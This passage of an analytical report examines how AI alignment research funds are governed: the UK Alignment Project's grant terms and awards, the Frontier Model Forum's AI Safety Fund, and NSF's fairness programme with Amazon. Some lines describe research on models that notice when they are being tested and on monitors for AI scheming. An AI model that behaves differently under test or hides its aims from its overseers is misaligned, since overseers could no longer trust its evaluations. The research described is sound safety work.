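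Payment in arrears protects public money. It also gives the funder leverage, because the recipient always has costs it has not yet recovered. The department reviews each grant monthly and can reduce it, change the performance measures or stop paying if it considers progress unsatisfactory.

Other clauses let the department change the scope of the work by giving reasonable written notice, while the recipient may not make any changes alone. If the cryptographer's method failed after two months and a different one looked promising, she would need the department's agreement to switch. Either side may end the grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. The standard wording allowed three months, but the department shortened it for this fund. The department accepts no liability for the cost of ending staff contracts, which makes it risky for a university to hire someone for the project.

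The department can demand its money back if a recipient's employee "brings the Authority into disrepute". The clause appears alongside others on dishonesty and is presumably meant for misconduct, but read literally it could cover a researcher who embarrassed the government with a true finding about a system it used. A court might well reject that reading, but a cautious university might not want to take the risk.

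The terms don't look like an attempt to control alignment research in particular. DSIT probably adapted them from a general form, since its *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot application grant funding agreement example*, for a training scheme, has much the same layout. The published version for the Alignment Project still has a margin comment in which an official asks whether a clause needs changing, and several of its cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist.

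One clause could limit companies' influence. Recipients must tell the department about any outside money for the same project before accepting it, and the department can block it without having to justify its decision. It could stop a developer from doubling the cryptographer's budget in return for an early look at her results, but it could also block money from a charity that criticised government policy.

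#### Ownership and the right to use results

Recipients own what they produce, and in return they give the department a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use it. The licence is non-exclusive, so the owner can also license the work to others, and sub-licensable, so the department can let others use it. Under the agreement, use includes publishing the material and selling products that contain it, as long as the purpose is to support other projects.

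The department could give the cryptographer's software to OpenAI, Anthropic or a university in another country without asking or paying her. The agreement does not define what counts as supporting other projects, so it is unclear whether a developer could then build the software into a commercial product. Some such right makes sense for the fund, even though a company would gain something from it, because a safety method does little for safety if developers cannot use it.

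The licence is also non-exclusive, so the department cannot use it to keep results from other people, a limit that matters more for influence. The department could use it to publish material that the recipient had left unpublished.

In the clarification document, UK AISI described the licence as going to "the Alignment Project" rather than the department. If that meant the whole coalition, every company in it would have the right to use the results directly. The signed agreement would normally determine who receives the licence, and the department's version grants it only to the department. A partner that issues its own agreement could write the licence in its own favour.

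#### Publication

When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish papers, UK AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. This could let a funder delay a paper or ask for changes, and applicants could not know what restrictions they would face before spending weeks on a proposal.

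The department's agreement gives researchers more freedom to publish than the answer suggests. It has no clause requiring approval of research papers, and it lets a grant cover the cost of publishing results. The recipient owns the results, and the confidentiality clause protects the department's own information. The cryptographer could therefore publish if she acknowledged the department's support and left out anything confidential that UK AISI had told her. The agreement for researchers funded by a company is not public, so it is unclear whether they have the same freedom.

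Recipients may not spend the grant on lobbying, which includes attempts to influence legislation or regulation. The cryptographer could still use it to give evidence to a parliamentary committee, respond to a relevant public consultation or offer independent advice based on her research. If she concluded that certain AI systems were too dangerous to release, she could tell Parliament when asked, but she would need other money to campaign for a ban.

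The publicity clauses mostly benefit the government. Recipients must name the programme and show the department's logo in publicity, and must help with visits, photographs and case studies for its promotional and fundraising work. This agreement does not require them to credit OpenAI or any other company. A company can still gain legitimacy from the publicity because the programme lists it as a backer.

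#### Investment in companies

Any equity investment would follow what UK AISI called "a standard venture capital model", and for-profit applicants had to accept additional terms from the funding partners. UK AISI promised to provide operational details later, including the timing of offers.

The department's influence over the cryptographer largely ends with her project, but an investor in a start-up keeps its shares until it sells them or the company closes. Investors commonly negotiate a seat on the board or a veto over major decisions, such as a sale of the company, and they can press a start-up towards products that customers will buy. This would affect alignment research most if the investor were itself an AI developer, since it could learn about a method early or buy the company outright. There is no sign that any developer invested through the Alignment Project.

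## What the Alignment Project funded and why no second round opened in 2026

The Alignment Project's first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, ranging from economic theory to experiments on whether AI models notice that they are being tested. When it announced the awards, UK AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year and gave no reason. By then it also said the first round had awarded the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new money.

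### Where the awards went

Applications came from 42 countries and awards went to eight. A low success rate alone would produce a similar pattern, even without a preference for a few rich countries. If every application had the same 7.5 percent chance, a country that sent in five would have received no awards about two times in three.

UK AISI published a full list of awardees and described three of the projects in its announcement. Recipients have described others, and CIFAR paid for four projects at Canadian universities. The table covers ten awards, a sixth of the total.

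| Subject | Recipient | Country | Type of recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic theory of rules, incentives and information | Yale, MIT and colleagues | United States | Universities |
| Predictable optimisers | Stanford | United States | University |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | United States | University |
| Data on honest human preferences | Stanford | United States | University |
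| Models that recognise tests | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Research institute |
| Scientist AI, a system designed to be safe | LawZero | Canada | Non-profit |
| Four projects under CIFAR's programme | Canadian universities | Canada | Universities |

These ten are a poor guide to the make-up of the whole portfolio. UK AISI picked its three to show the portfolio's range, and the other seven stand out because a university or funder publicised them. None is British, which is almost certainly a coincidence. None is a start-up either, although UK AISI had invited start-ups and independent teams to apply alongside universities and non-profits.

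### What the researchers are doing

The project furthest from developers' usual work is led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They use mechanism design, a branch of economics in which researchers start from a desired outcome and look for rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it. In one standard example, the highest bidder wins an auction but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The team combines this with information design, the study of who should know what.

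One part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the resulting trade-offs. For instance, an assistant that learns what its user likes might become more helpful but also more inclined to flatter. The other part concerns memory, which designers can erase in an AI system but employers cannot erase in their staff. In principle, an overseer could ask a system a question, wipe its memory, ask again and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Theories of this kind assume that each party pursues its goals fairly consistently, and it is unclear how well that describes today's models.

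If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) said that Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping would build tools to measure this ability and techniques to counteract it. They plan to release benchmarks, methods for finding signals inside a model, and code for altering those signals while the model runs. For example, if they found a signal that appears when a model treats a question as a test, they could suppress it and repeat the test. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour would have depended partly on noticing the test.

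The team will make its results open source, so both developers and their critics can use them for free. The institute announced its award on 10 February, nine days before OpenAI announced its grant to the fund, so UK AISI had decided on at least one award before OpenAI's involvement was public. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of its role but does not establish when the company committed its money.

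LawZero, a non-profit founded by the fund's adviser Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would keep track of where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that it can separate fact from opinion. It would treat a forum post claiming that a medicine is useless as evidence of what someone wrote, not as a fact about the medicine. One component would propose hypotheses and another would check them, and the two would communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue goals of its own, as possible. People could still misread the reasoning, because two components trained together could come to use ordinary words in unusual ways. UK AISI, which is funding the project, said the work "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems", but the project is only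 starting and this is still a hope.

The Stanford work on optimisers is close to commercial practice, because every developer needs an optimiser. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will study whether their method makes training predictable. They will also test whether a change to a model's attention blocks, the parts that relate words to one another, speeds up training and improves performance. Faster training would be valuable to any developer, whether or not the safety idea works.

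*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two other Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is formulating a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, is studying what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. This project also bears directly on what companies do, because developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and people sometimes choose the more flattering one.

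### How the awards compare with the published priorities

UK AISI organised its priorities by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the six projects described above cover most of that range. It listed mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields in the portfolio. OpenAI also named game theory, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much computing a problem requires), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. None of the six projects is clearly about cognitive science, cryptography or computational complexity, so any awards in those fields must be among the other projects.

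The main emphasis of the priorities is also hard to find in these six awards. UK AISI wrote in its research agenda, *The Alignment Project*, that many of its alignment questions focused on scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. LawZero's project comes closest, since one component checks the other's claims. Applicants could propose their own topics, though, and the other awards may include plenty of work on debate.

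UK AISI had also said it chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Economic theory fits that description well, but research on models that recognise when they are being tested fits it less well, because developers already have an obvious reason to pay for it.

Sorting all 60 projects by priority area would not settle how well they match the fund's list, because the count would depend on whether a project that claims several areas appears once or several times. The ELLIS Institute, for example, claimed that its one project would advance six areas, including the study of training, the inspection of models' internal workings and the safety of AI that does AI research. Applicants also had a reason to claim many areas, because they had to explain how their work fitted the priorities.

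### Why the average award misleads

The average award of £450,000 is a poor guide to what a typical project received. UK AISI reported that the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and very different sets of awards would fit both figures. For example, 25 awards of £1 million and 35 of £50,000 would average about £450,000, but most recipients would have received only £50,000. The median award, the midpoint when all 60 are ranked by size, could be anywhere from £50,000 to about £820,000.

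The known awards vary a lot in size. Each of the four Canadian projects received C$165,000 (about £90,000) for its first year. If they count among the 60, they make up 7 percent of the projects but little more than 1 percent of the money, so counting projects by country would greatly overstate those universities' share of the funding. The ELLIS award pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. Its value is not public, but if each researcher cost £60,000 a year, salaries alone would come to £600,000.

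The length of the ELLIS project is also unexpected, because the institute named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the project's funder, and UK AISI had recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly. Either UK AISI relaxed its recommendation, or a partner paid and the institute credited the department as the fund's leader.

OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about twelve projects at the average award size, but only about six at the largest, and it could cover as many as 38 at the smallest. The number of researchers who depend on OpenAI's money could therefore be much higher or lower than an estimate based on the average award.

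### Results by late 2026

In August 2026, UK AISI's home page for the fund listed awards but no findings. It was early to expect findings from a two-year project like the one in Tübingen, which would have been a quarter of the way through if it began in February. Projects of four to six months should have finished by the autumn if they started promptly, but researchers usually need several more months to write a paper and get it through peer review.

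When papers appear, it will be hard to tell how much the fund contributed to them. For example, Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed their optimiser before the award, so a paper on it might describe work the fund did not pay for. Recipients on the department's grant terms must acknowledge its support, which will make their papers easier to find but won't show which would have been written anyway.

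A better test would compare the later work of the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win an award with that of the winners who only just passed, much as Hünermund and Czarnitzki compared neighbouring firms in the Eurostars ranking. UK AISI would have to give researchers its rankings, and with so few projects near the cut-off, only a large difference would be detectable.

### The second round that did not open

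On 19 February 2026, the UK government said that a second round was "due to open this summer", and UK AISI told researchers the same. In March, UK AISI still expected applications to reopen in the summer. By August, it had replaced this with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run "further academic grant programs". The notice does not rule out a second round in 2027.

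UK AISI's August page implies that the first round used up the whole sum of over £27 million, which would have left nothing for a second. The February announcements could have given the impression that money remained, because the UK government said that the sum was "now available" and UK AISI called the 60 recipients its first cohort. UK AISI may have expected its partners to pledge more than they did, or it may have spent more on the first round than it planned. It has not said which. The August page also put the number of funded projects at "over 60", so UK AISI may have made a few awards after February.

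A second round could have been smaller than the first. Funding all 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals at the average award would have cost about £18 million, and research sponsors had already helped to improve them. Some may not have deserved funding, but all the unsuccessful applicants, including those UK AISI had rejected at the first stage, had reason to expect another chance within months.

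### Resolution

UK AISI's leadership changed between February and August. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist when the fund opened in July 2025, and said then that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", as Transformer reported. He now leads Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. It started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

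The money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it called the grant its largest ever for AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

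The guaranteed part is worth about £80 million, three times the Alignment Project's total. The full $160 million is more than thirteen times what the same funder spent on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the Alignment Project opened.

Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment and to run small and medium-sized experiments, without training large models. This overlaps with the Alignment Project's interest in theory, but Resolution hires its own staff, at salaries well above those in universities and non-profits, and has only a small budget for grants to others. A mathematician who wants to stay at her university would gain little from Resolution unless she won one of those grants, and she might find it harder to hire an assistant if Resolution offers higher pay.

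The grant was also much faster. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to awards. The difference was partly because one funder was judging one organisation, whereas the Alignment Project had to compare hundreds of applicants, most of whom would never have had a private conversation with a large funder.

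Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so no AI developer has a say in its work through a contribution. Its later funding may still be connected to developers. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources, and it expects a large inflow of philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned public offering. People made rich by a developer's success would then be paying for research into the dangers of its products, even if the company had no part in the grant.

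The order of events is the only public evidence that Irving's new role is connected to the lack of a second round. Resolution must have been talking to Coefficient Giving by about the end of May, between UK AISI's March and August notices. The Alignment Project relied heavily on UK AISI's alignment researchers, so losing senior people would have made another round harder to run. But UK AISI did not mention Irving or Resolution in its August notice, and Resolution did not mention the Alignment Project in its announcement.

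### Ministers, budgets and other grants

The UK government's leadership also changed during 2026. In September, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) named John Healey as Chancellor. Kanishka Narayan, who had welcomed OpenAI and Microsoft to the fund in February, was still AI minister. Because he stayed, a deliberate break with the earlier policy is less likely, although a new Chancellor could have reviewed spending for other reasons. No minister has publicly linked the lack of a second round to the change in leadership.

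The government did pledge more money for UK AISI that autumn, the £120 million in its AI security package. The pledge came after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had increased pressure on governments to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the money is for UK AISI's testing and research. The sum is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded, but neither article specifies how much, if any, will go to outside researchers.

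UK AISI's earlier programmes suggest what its promised academic grants might look like. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered universities and non-profits grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and safety, and the older Systemic Safety Grants, which supported 20 projects. A new programme on the Challenge Fund's terms would cap awards at a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum and exclude start-ups. If UK AISI paid for it alone, companies would have no formal role in choosing projects, but researchers would lose the extra money and computing the coalition provided.

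## The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum

The AI Safety Fund pays for research on the risks of advanced AI models, using money from four AI developers and four philanthropic donors. No government contributes to it or helps to run it. The developers announced the fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An outside non-profit managed the grants until 2025, when it began to close down and the Forum took over. The developers oversee the Forum, and the grants it manages pay for research on their own products.

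### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit but not a charity. According to its *Our mission*, it belongs to the US tax category 501(c)(6), which covers business associations, is funded by its members' fees and does no lobbying. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

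The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, names four philanthropic donors: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Forum's later pages list Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. Two of the donors had ties to the developers, since Schmidt used to run Google and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. The announcement does not break down the $10 million by contributor, so the four companies may have paid nearly all of it or less than half.

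Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences later backed the Alignment Project as well. Of the two funds, Google supports only the AI Safety Fund.

The companies also decided that the fund would mainly pay for new ways of evaluating models and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find harmful behaviour. The research would focus on potentially dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, a government body wrote the research priorities.

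Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and in the announcement they called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. This claim is only partly convincing. Grants do pay outsiders to look for flaws, but outsiders also need permission to probe the systems and someone at the company who will act on their reports, and a research fund provides neither.

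### Meridian's role

The companies chose the Meridian Institute, a US non-profit called Meridian Prime in some documents, to administer the fund. The donors' money seems to have formed a common pool, because the launch announcement mentions no share reserved for any donor's preferred projects. If so, no company could individually fund a proposal it favoured, whereas the Alignment Project's rules allow this. A company's influence would depend on its access to the people who spent the money.

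An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience was to support Meridian Institute's work. In its announcements, the Forum did not name the members or say how many came from companies or whether they would see proposals. Meridian's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also described a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise.

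Besides this committee, Meridian probably used a separate group of reviewers to score proposals. Its later calls for proposals mention "grant evaluators", and two of those calls still have a page footer from a May 2024 draft of terms of reference for a technical review. If company experts only advised on topics, the funders were fairly far removed from individual awards. If they also reviewed proposals, a developer's employee could have marked down a project that would embarrass the developer.

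### The first round, by invitation

Meridian announced the first grants in April 2024, in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Only invited researchers could apply. The grants paid for methods of evaluating models, including red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Meridian promised to name the recipients in July and to publish their results on the fund's website. Neither this announcement nor the Forum's announcement of the second round gives the number or value of the first grants.

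Inviting applicants saves months, and it makes sense when few people work in the field. But outsiders cannot compare the winners with researchers who were not invited, so they cannot tell whether the selection favoured groups on good terms with developers.

Meridian would fund only projects on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models, meaning versions that customers could already use. Researchers can study these without special access, and the companies don't have to show unreleased models to outsiders. However, a funded team finds a danger only after the public has the model. The restriction also excludes most theory, so the economists in the Alignment Project would have had little chance of a grant.

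### The second round, by open call

The companies had promised a request for proposals (RFP) within a few months of the launch, but the first open one came almost thirteen months later. On 18 November 2024, Meridian published the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity. A third *RFP* (2024), on AI agents and the authentication of AI-generated media, followed on 16 December.

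The first two calls offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, with a target of eight to ten projects in total. The third set a limit of $500,000. All projects had to finish within a year. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply.

The topics went well beyond the evaluations that the companies emphasised at the launch. The biosecurity call, for example, also covered ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that clever prompts or further training could not restore it. The call on agents included ways to give each agent a verifiable identity, and scalable oversight, which is also a main theme of the Alignment Project.

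The reading lists in the calls included papers by Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of the biosecurity list came from elsewhere. One entry, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, recommended risk assessments over evaluations for biological AI tools, although the fund was mainly interested in evaluations. This is modest evidence that the companies did not dictate the lists.

On 11 December 2025, the Forum named the recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million in total. The Forum did not say which funding call each project came under, so the grouping below is based on the projects' titles.

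| Probable subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Biosecurity or agents | SecureBio | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
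| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | People's performance in security work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of human performance on industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Security risks of agents that operate a computer |
| Agents | Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents |
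| Agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents |
| Agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in groups of language models |
| General | FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers |

Most of these projects measure what AI systems can do or what people can do with them. Morgan State's project closely fits the cybersecurity call, which was for uplift studies comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. The comparison groups were to include people with other aids, such as internet access or an expert coach. Without these groups, researchers may attribute to the AI an advantage that a search engine would also have given.

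Apollo Research's project is the closest to alignment research as the Alignment Project defines it. Apollo is building a black-box monitor for scheming, which is when a model hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Such a monitor assesses an agent by its visible behaviour rather than its internal workings, so an outside team can develop one without the developer's private files. None of the eleven titles mentions AI-generated media, although the third call had a topic devoted to it.

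The average award was a little over $450,000, or about £340,000, compared with £450,000 in the Alignment Project. About 10 percent of proposals succeeded, slightly more than the Alignment Project's 7.5 percent. The Forum published the results nearly eleven months after the January 2025 deadlines, while the Alignment Project took about five months. Some recipients may have heard much earlier, since the Forum wrote in December that they had already received the money.

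### Critical research, publication and dangerous findings

All three calls state that the fund is "independent of its funders" and that critical views of the funders will not rule out a proposal. This is a clearer promise than anything in the Alignment Project's application documents. If a team proposed to show that one donor's safeguards fail more often than a rival's, Meridian could not properly reject the proposal for fear of embarrassing the donor. But Meridian could still have given it a low score for feasibility or relevance, and applicants had no way to check the reason. The promise also covers only the award, not publication of the results.

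The eight criteria that reviewers used to judge proposals covered publication. Applicants needed a plan for other scientists to give feedback and validate the findings. They were also to make their results freely available under open-source licences, unless open access could cause harm or compromise privacy, in which case they had to justify the limits.

Under the ethics criterion, applicants also needed a procedure for recognising and handling security-sensitive findings, especially unexpected ones. The biosecurity call, for example, covers whether a model could hide part of the production of a biological weapon, such as by ordering some steps from contract laboratories. A team that saw a model do this could publish its scoring method but withhold the instructions that produced the behaviour.

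The same criterion limits how realistic such a test can be, because researchers may not mislead contract laboratories without their informed consent. But a test of whether a laboratory would notice a suspicious order works best when the staff don't know they are being tested. The team would probably need consent from a manager who agreed not to warn the staff, and the laboratories most willing to agree may be the most careful ones.

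The calls let applicants design the procedure and do not specify whom they must tell about a dangerous finding. In a government-led fund, the public body in charge is an obvious first contact. A team with a grant from the AI Safety Fund could tell the developer, a government agency or the fund. A developer can fix its product quickly but has reasons to keep the problem quiet, while an agency can warn other developers and the public but may be slower.

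Any binding duty of this kind would be in the grant agreement. Meridian published a template of the agreement and a conflict-of-interest policy, and applicants had to confirm before applying that they could sign the agreement. Applicants to the Alignment Project had no such certainty about publishing. Meridian also asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, which they could refuse.

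### The move to the Forum

The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum began to manage the AI Safety Fund directly. According to a notice on the fund's former home page, which survives in an unofficial copy, the Forum was well suited to the role because of its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities.

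That connection is an advantage for some purposes. The Forum's staff hear from the companies which risks worry them, and can pass a grantee's findings to the right people. The Forum also runs an information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025, and by February 2026 it was reporting on its members' exchange of information about threats and vulnerabilities. A finding that reached the Forum through a grant could reach several developers at once.

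The connection also gives the companies that pay for the fund much more direct influence over its decisions. Under Meridian, a company that wanted to stop a project had to persuade an outside organisation or its advisory committee. Now the fund's manager reports to a board of company representatives. The staff already know which findings their employers would dislike, so nobody on the board would need to give an instruction. Amazon and Meta are Forum members but are not among the fund's listed donors, while the philanthropies that did pay are not members.

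Rivalry between the companies provides some protection. Anthropic's and OpenAI's representatives, for example, would have no reason to help Google's representative block a study of Google's models. But the companies also share interests, such as avoiding evidence that would justify stricter regulation of them all, and no one on the board would oppose them on those matters.

The Forum could restore much of the fund's independence by appointing outside reviewers, giving the philanthropies a vote or hiring another administrator. It has not described any such safeguard. Hiring another administrator could have used up a noticeable share of the small fund's remaining money, so keeping the work in-house was reasonable on cost grounds. The Forum wrote on an earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page that Meridian Prime administered the fund independently. In the version online in August 2026, it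 wrote that it had managed the fund directly since Meridian's announcement.

It is unclear whether Meridian's evaluators or the Forum chose the eleven winning proposals. The proposals arrived five months before the handover, and according to the notice on the old home page, the Forum would announce the results later. Meridian's evaluators may have chosen the winners before the handover, leaving the Forum only to publish the list, or the Forum may have made some or all of the choices itself. In December, the Forum wrote only of "a rigorous review process". The winners do not seem to have been chosen to spare the developers, since several projects test for dangerous abilities in the kind of models they sell, but the rejected proposals would be better evidence.

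### What remains of the $10 million

The second round used a little over $5 million, about half of the original pledge. The other half had to cover the first round and any fees for Meridian, and how much is left is unknown. If, for example, the first round cost $2 million and administration $1 million, about $2 million would remain, enough for four or five more projects of average size. The Forum still described the fund as worth "$10 million+" in August 2026, as the companies had in 2023, so Amazon and Meta do not seem to have contributed a substantial new sum when they joined.

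The fund therefore had money left after turning down about 90 proposals. The reviewers may have found them too weak, or the Forum may have preferred to keep some money for projects it chose itself. It plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, whereas the 2024 calls also welcomed relevant ideas that were not on their lists. A narrow brief can produce useful results faster, but it gives more power to the Forum, which now decides what counts as a bottleneck. The Forum has not said whether researchers will be able to compete for this money, and as of September 2026 it had listed no announcement about the fund since the eleven awards.

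## Two US National Science Foundation programmes with AI companies

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that provides about a quarter of the federal money for basic research at universities, has run two AI programmes with companies. In the first, NSF and Amazon shared the cost of grants for research on fairness, which includes the study of AI systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others. Amazon had no vote on who received the grants. The second, a pilot that started in January 2024, gives researchers computing and access to AI models. Companies provide much of this, and their representatives help to match their products to projects. Alignment research is at most a small part of either programme.

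### The fairness programme with Amazon

Amazon had a direct interest in fairness research because it sold Rekognition, a service that analyses faces in images. VentureBeat reported when the programme began that MIT researchers had found Rekognition could not reliably tell the sex of people with darker skin in some conditions, a finding Amazon disputed. The American Civil Liberties Union had reported that, in its own test, the service wrongly identified 28 members of Congress as criminals.

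In March 2019, NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years, according to the engineering society ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years, at $750,000 to $1.25 million each. Two more calls followed, and by the third, NSF (2021) had lowered the range per project to $600,000 to $1 million, which let it support more teams.

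The programme funded 34 projects in all. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* gives a total of 21 for the first two rounds. NSF (2021) named 11 second-round winners, which leaves ten for the first. NSF (2022) announced 13 third-round projects that would share up to $9.5 million. That round was apparently the last, and NSF has since archived the programme's page.

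Amazon's share of the cost is harder to find. In its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF warned that its list of awards shows only its own part of each budget. The sums that Amazon published for the third round also seem to show only NSF's part. Eleven of the 13 add up to $5.1 million, so to reach the $9.5 million total, the other two teams would have needed about $2.2 million each, more than twice the maximum. If the published sums are NSF's part, and the other two projects were of average size, NSF paid about $6 million and Amazon about $3.5 million, a little over a third. NSF's money alone would then have covered about eight of the 13 projects.

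### Who chose the projects

NSF published a detailed rule separating Amazon from the review, while applicants to the Alignment Project lacked that detail. NSF ran the review, and Amazon could not take part in it, watch it or receive any proposals. Usually three to ten outside experts read each application. An NSF programme officer considered their advice and made a recommendation, and the NSF division director decided. Amazon learned only totals, such as how many proposals came in and how many received each rating. Once NSF had chosen the winners, it gave Amazon their names, email addresses, institutions and budgets so that Amazon could pay them.

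Under this rule, a team that planned to expose faults in Amazon's products could apply without Amazon finding out, and the company could not collect ideas from unsuccessful applicants. The 2019 call set no limits on who could lead a project. NSF closed this gap in the 2021 call by barring Amazon's employees and consultants from taking part in that capacity, though a professor who also consulted for Amazon could still apply as a professor.

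The rule did not cover the topics. The call presents NSF and Amazon jointly as wanting AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and it does not identify who drew up the list of subjects. Lead researchers needed expertise in computer science, and every project had to include computational innovation and explain how it would test its ideas in real systems. A law professor without that expertise could not have led a project on whether the police should use face recognition at all, and the question would have fitted the call badly. Amazon may have had nothing to do with this emphasis on computing, since NSF's computing directorate ran the programme with its social science directorate, and computer scientists tend to write calls for research in their own field.

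Several winning projects were close to Amazon's business. In the third round, these included work on face recognition at Michigan State University, speech recognition at the University of Illinois, and fair pricing, auctions and marketing at Columbia University. Others, such as Harvard's work on decisions about where to resettle refugees, had no obvious link to it. The subjects alone don't show that the programme was lenient towards Amazon. The Illinois team, for example, planned tests that could show, without access to a speech recogniser's inner workings, whether it fails people with regional accents or disabilities, and anyone could apply such tests to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

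### What Amazon got for its money

Each team received a grant from NSF and a contract or gift from Amazon. Applicants submitted a single budget and learned how it would be split only after they had won. Amazon had no vote on the award, but NSF and Amazon each managed its own agreement at its own discretion, so a team that fell out with Amazon could have lost perhaps a third of its budget.

Amazon could require phone calls, meetings, laboratory visits and reports in its own format, and NSF could join the calls and meetings. NSF instructed the researchers not to give Amazon anything confidential, and it did not share its own project reports with the company. Amazon's staff could advise a team or take its students as interns if the team agreed. No team had to take their advice or use Amazon's computing. At least one person from each project had to attend two meetings a year, one in Washington,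 DC, and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

The terms on ownership favoured Amazon more. Researchers had to release their code under open-source licences such as BSD or Apache, which let anyone use it, including in commercial products. NSF and Amazon ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. This suited companies that wanted to build the results into their own software. Exceptions needed the agreement of both NSF and Amazon, so Amazon did have a veto here.

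Researchers could patent their inventions, but they had to give NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence, which Amazon could extend to others. If a team patented a method for correcting bias in speech recognition, Amazon could use it at no charge, while Google might have to pay. The department that runs the Alignment Project takes a similar licence for itself, but its published agreement doesn't give one to any company.

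Teams had to publish all their results promptly and could hold back data and software only long enough to file a patent. Amazon had no right to approve papers, but researchers had to acknowledge its support, along with NSF's, in reports and papers.

### Benkler's objection

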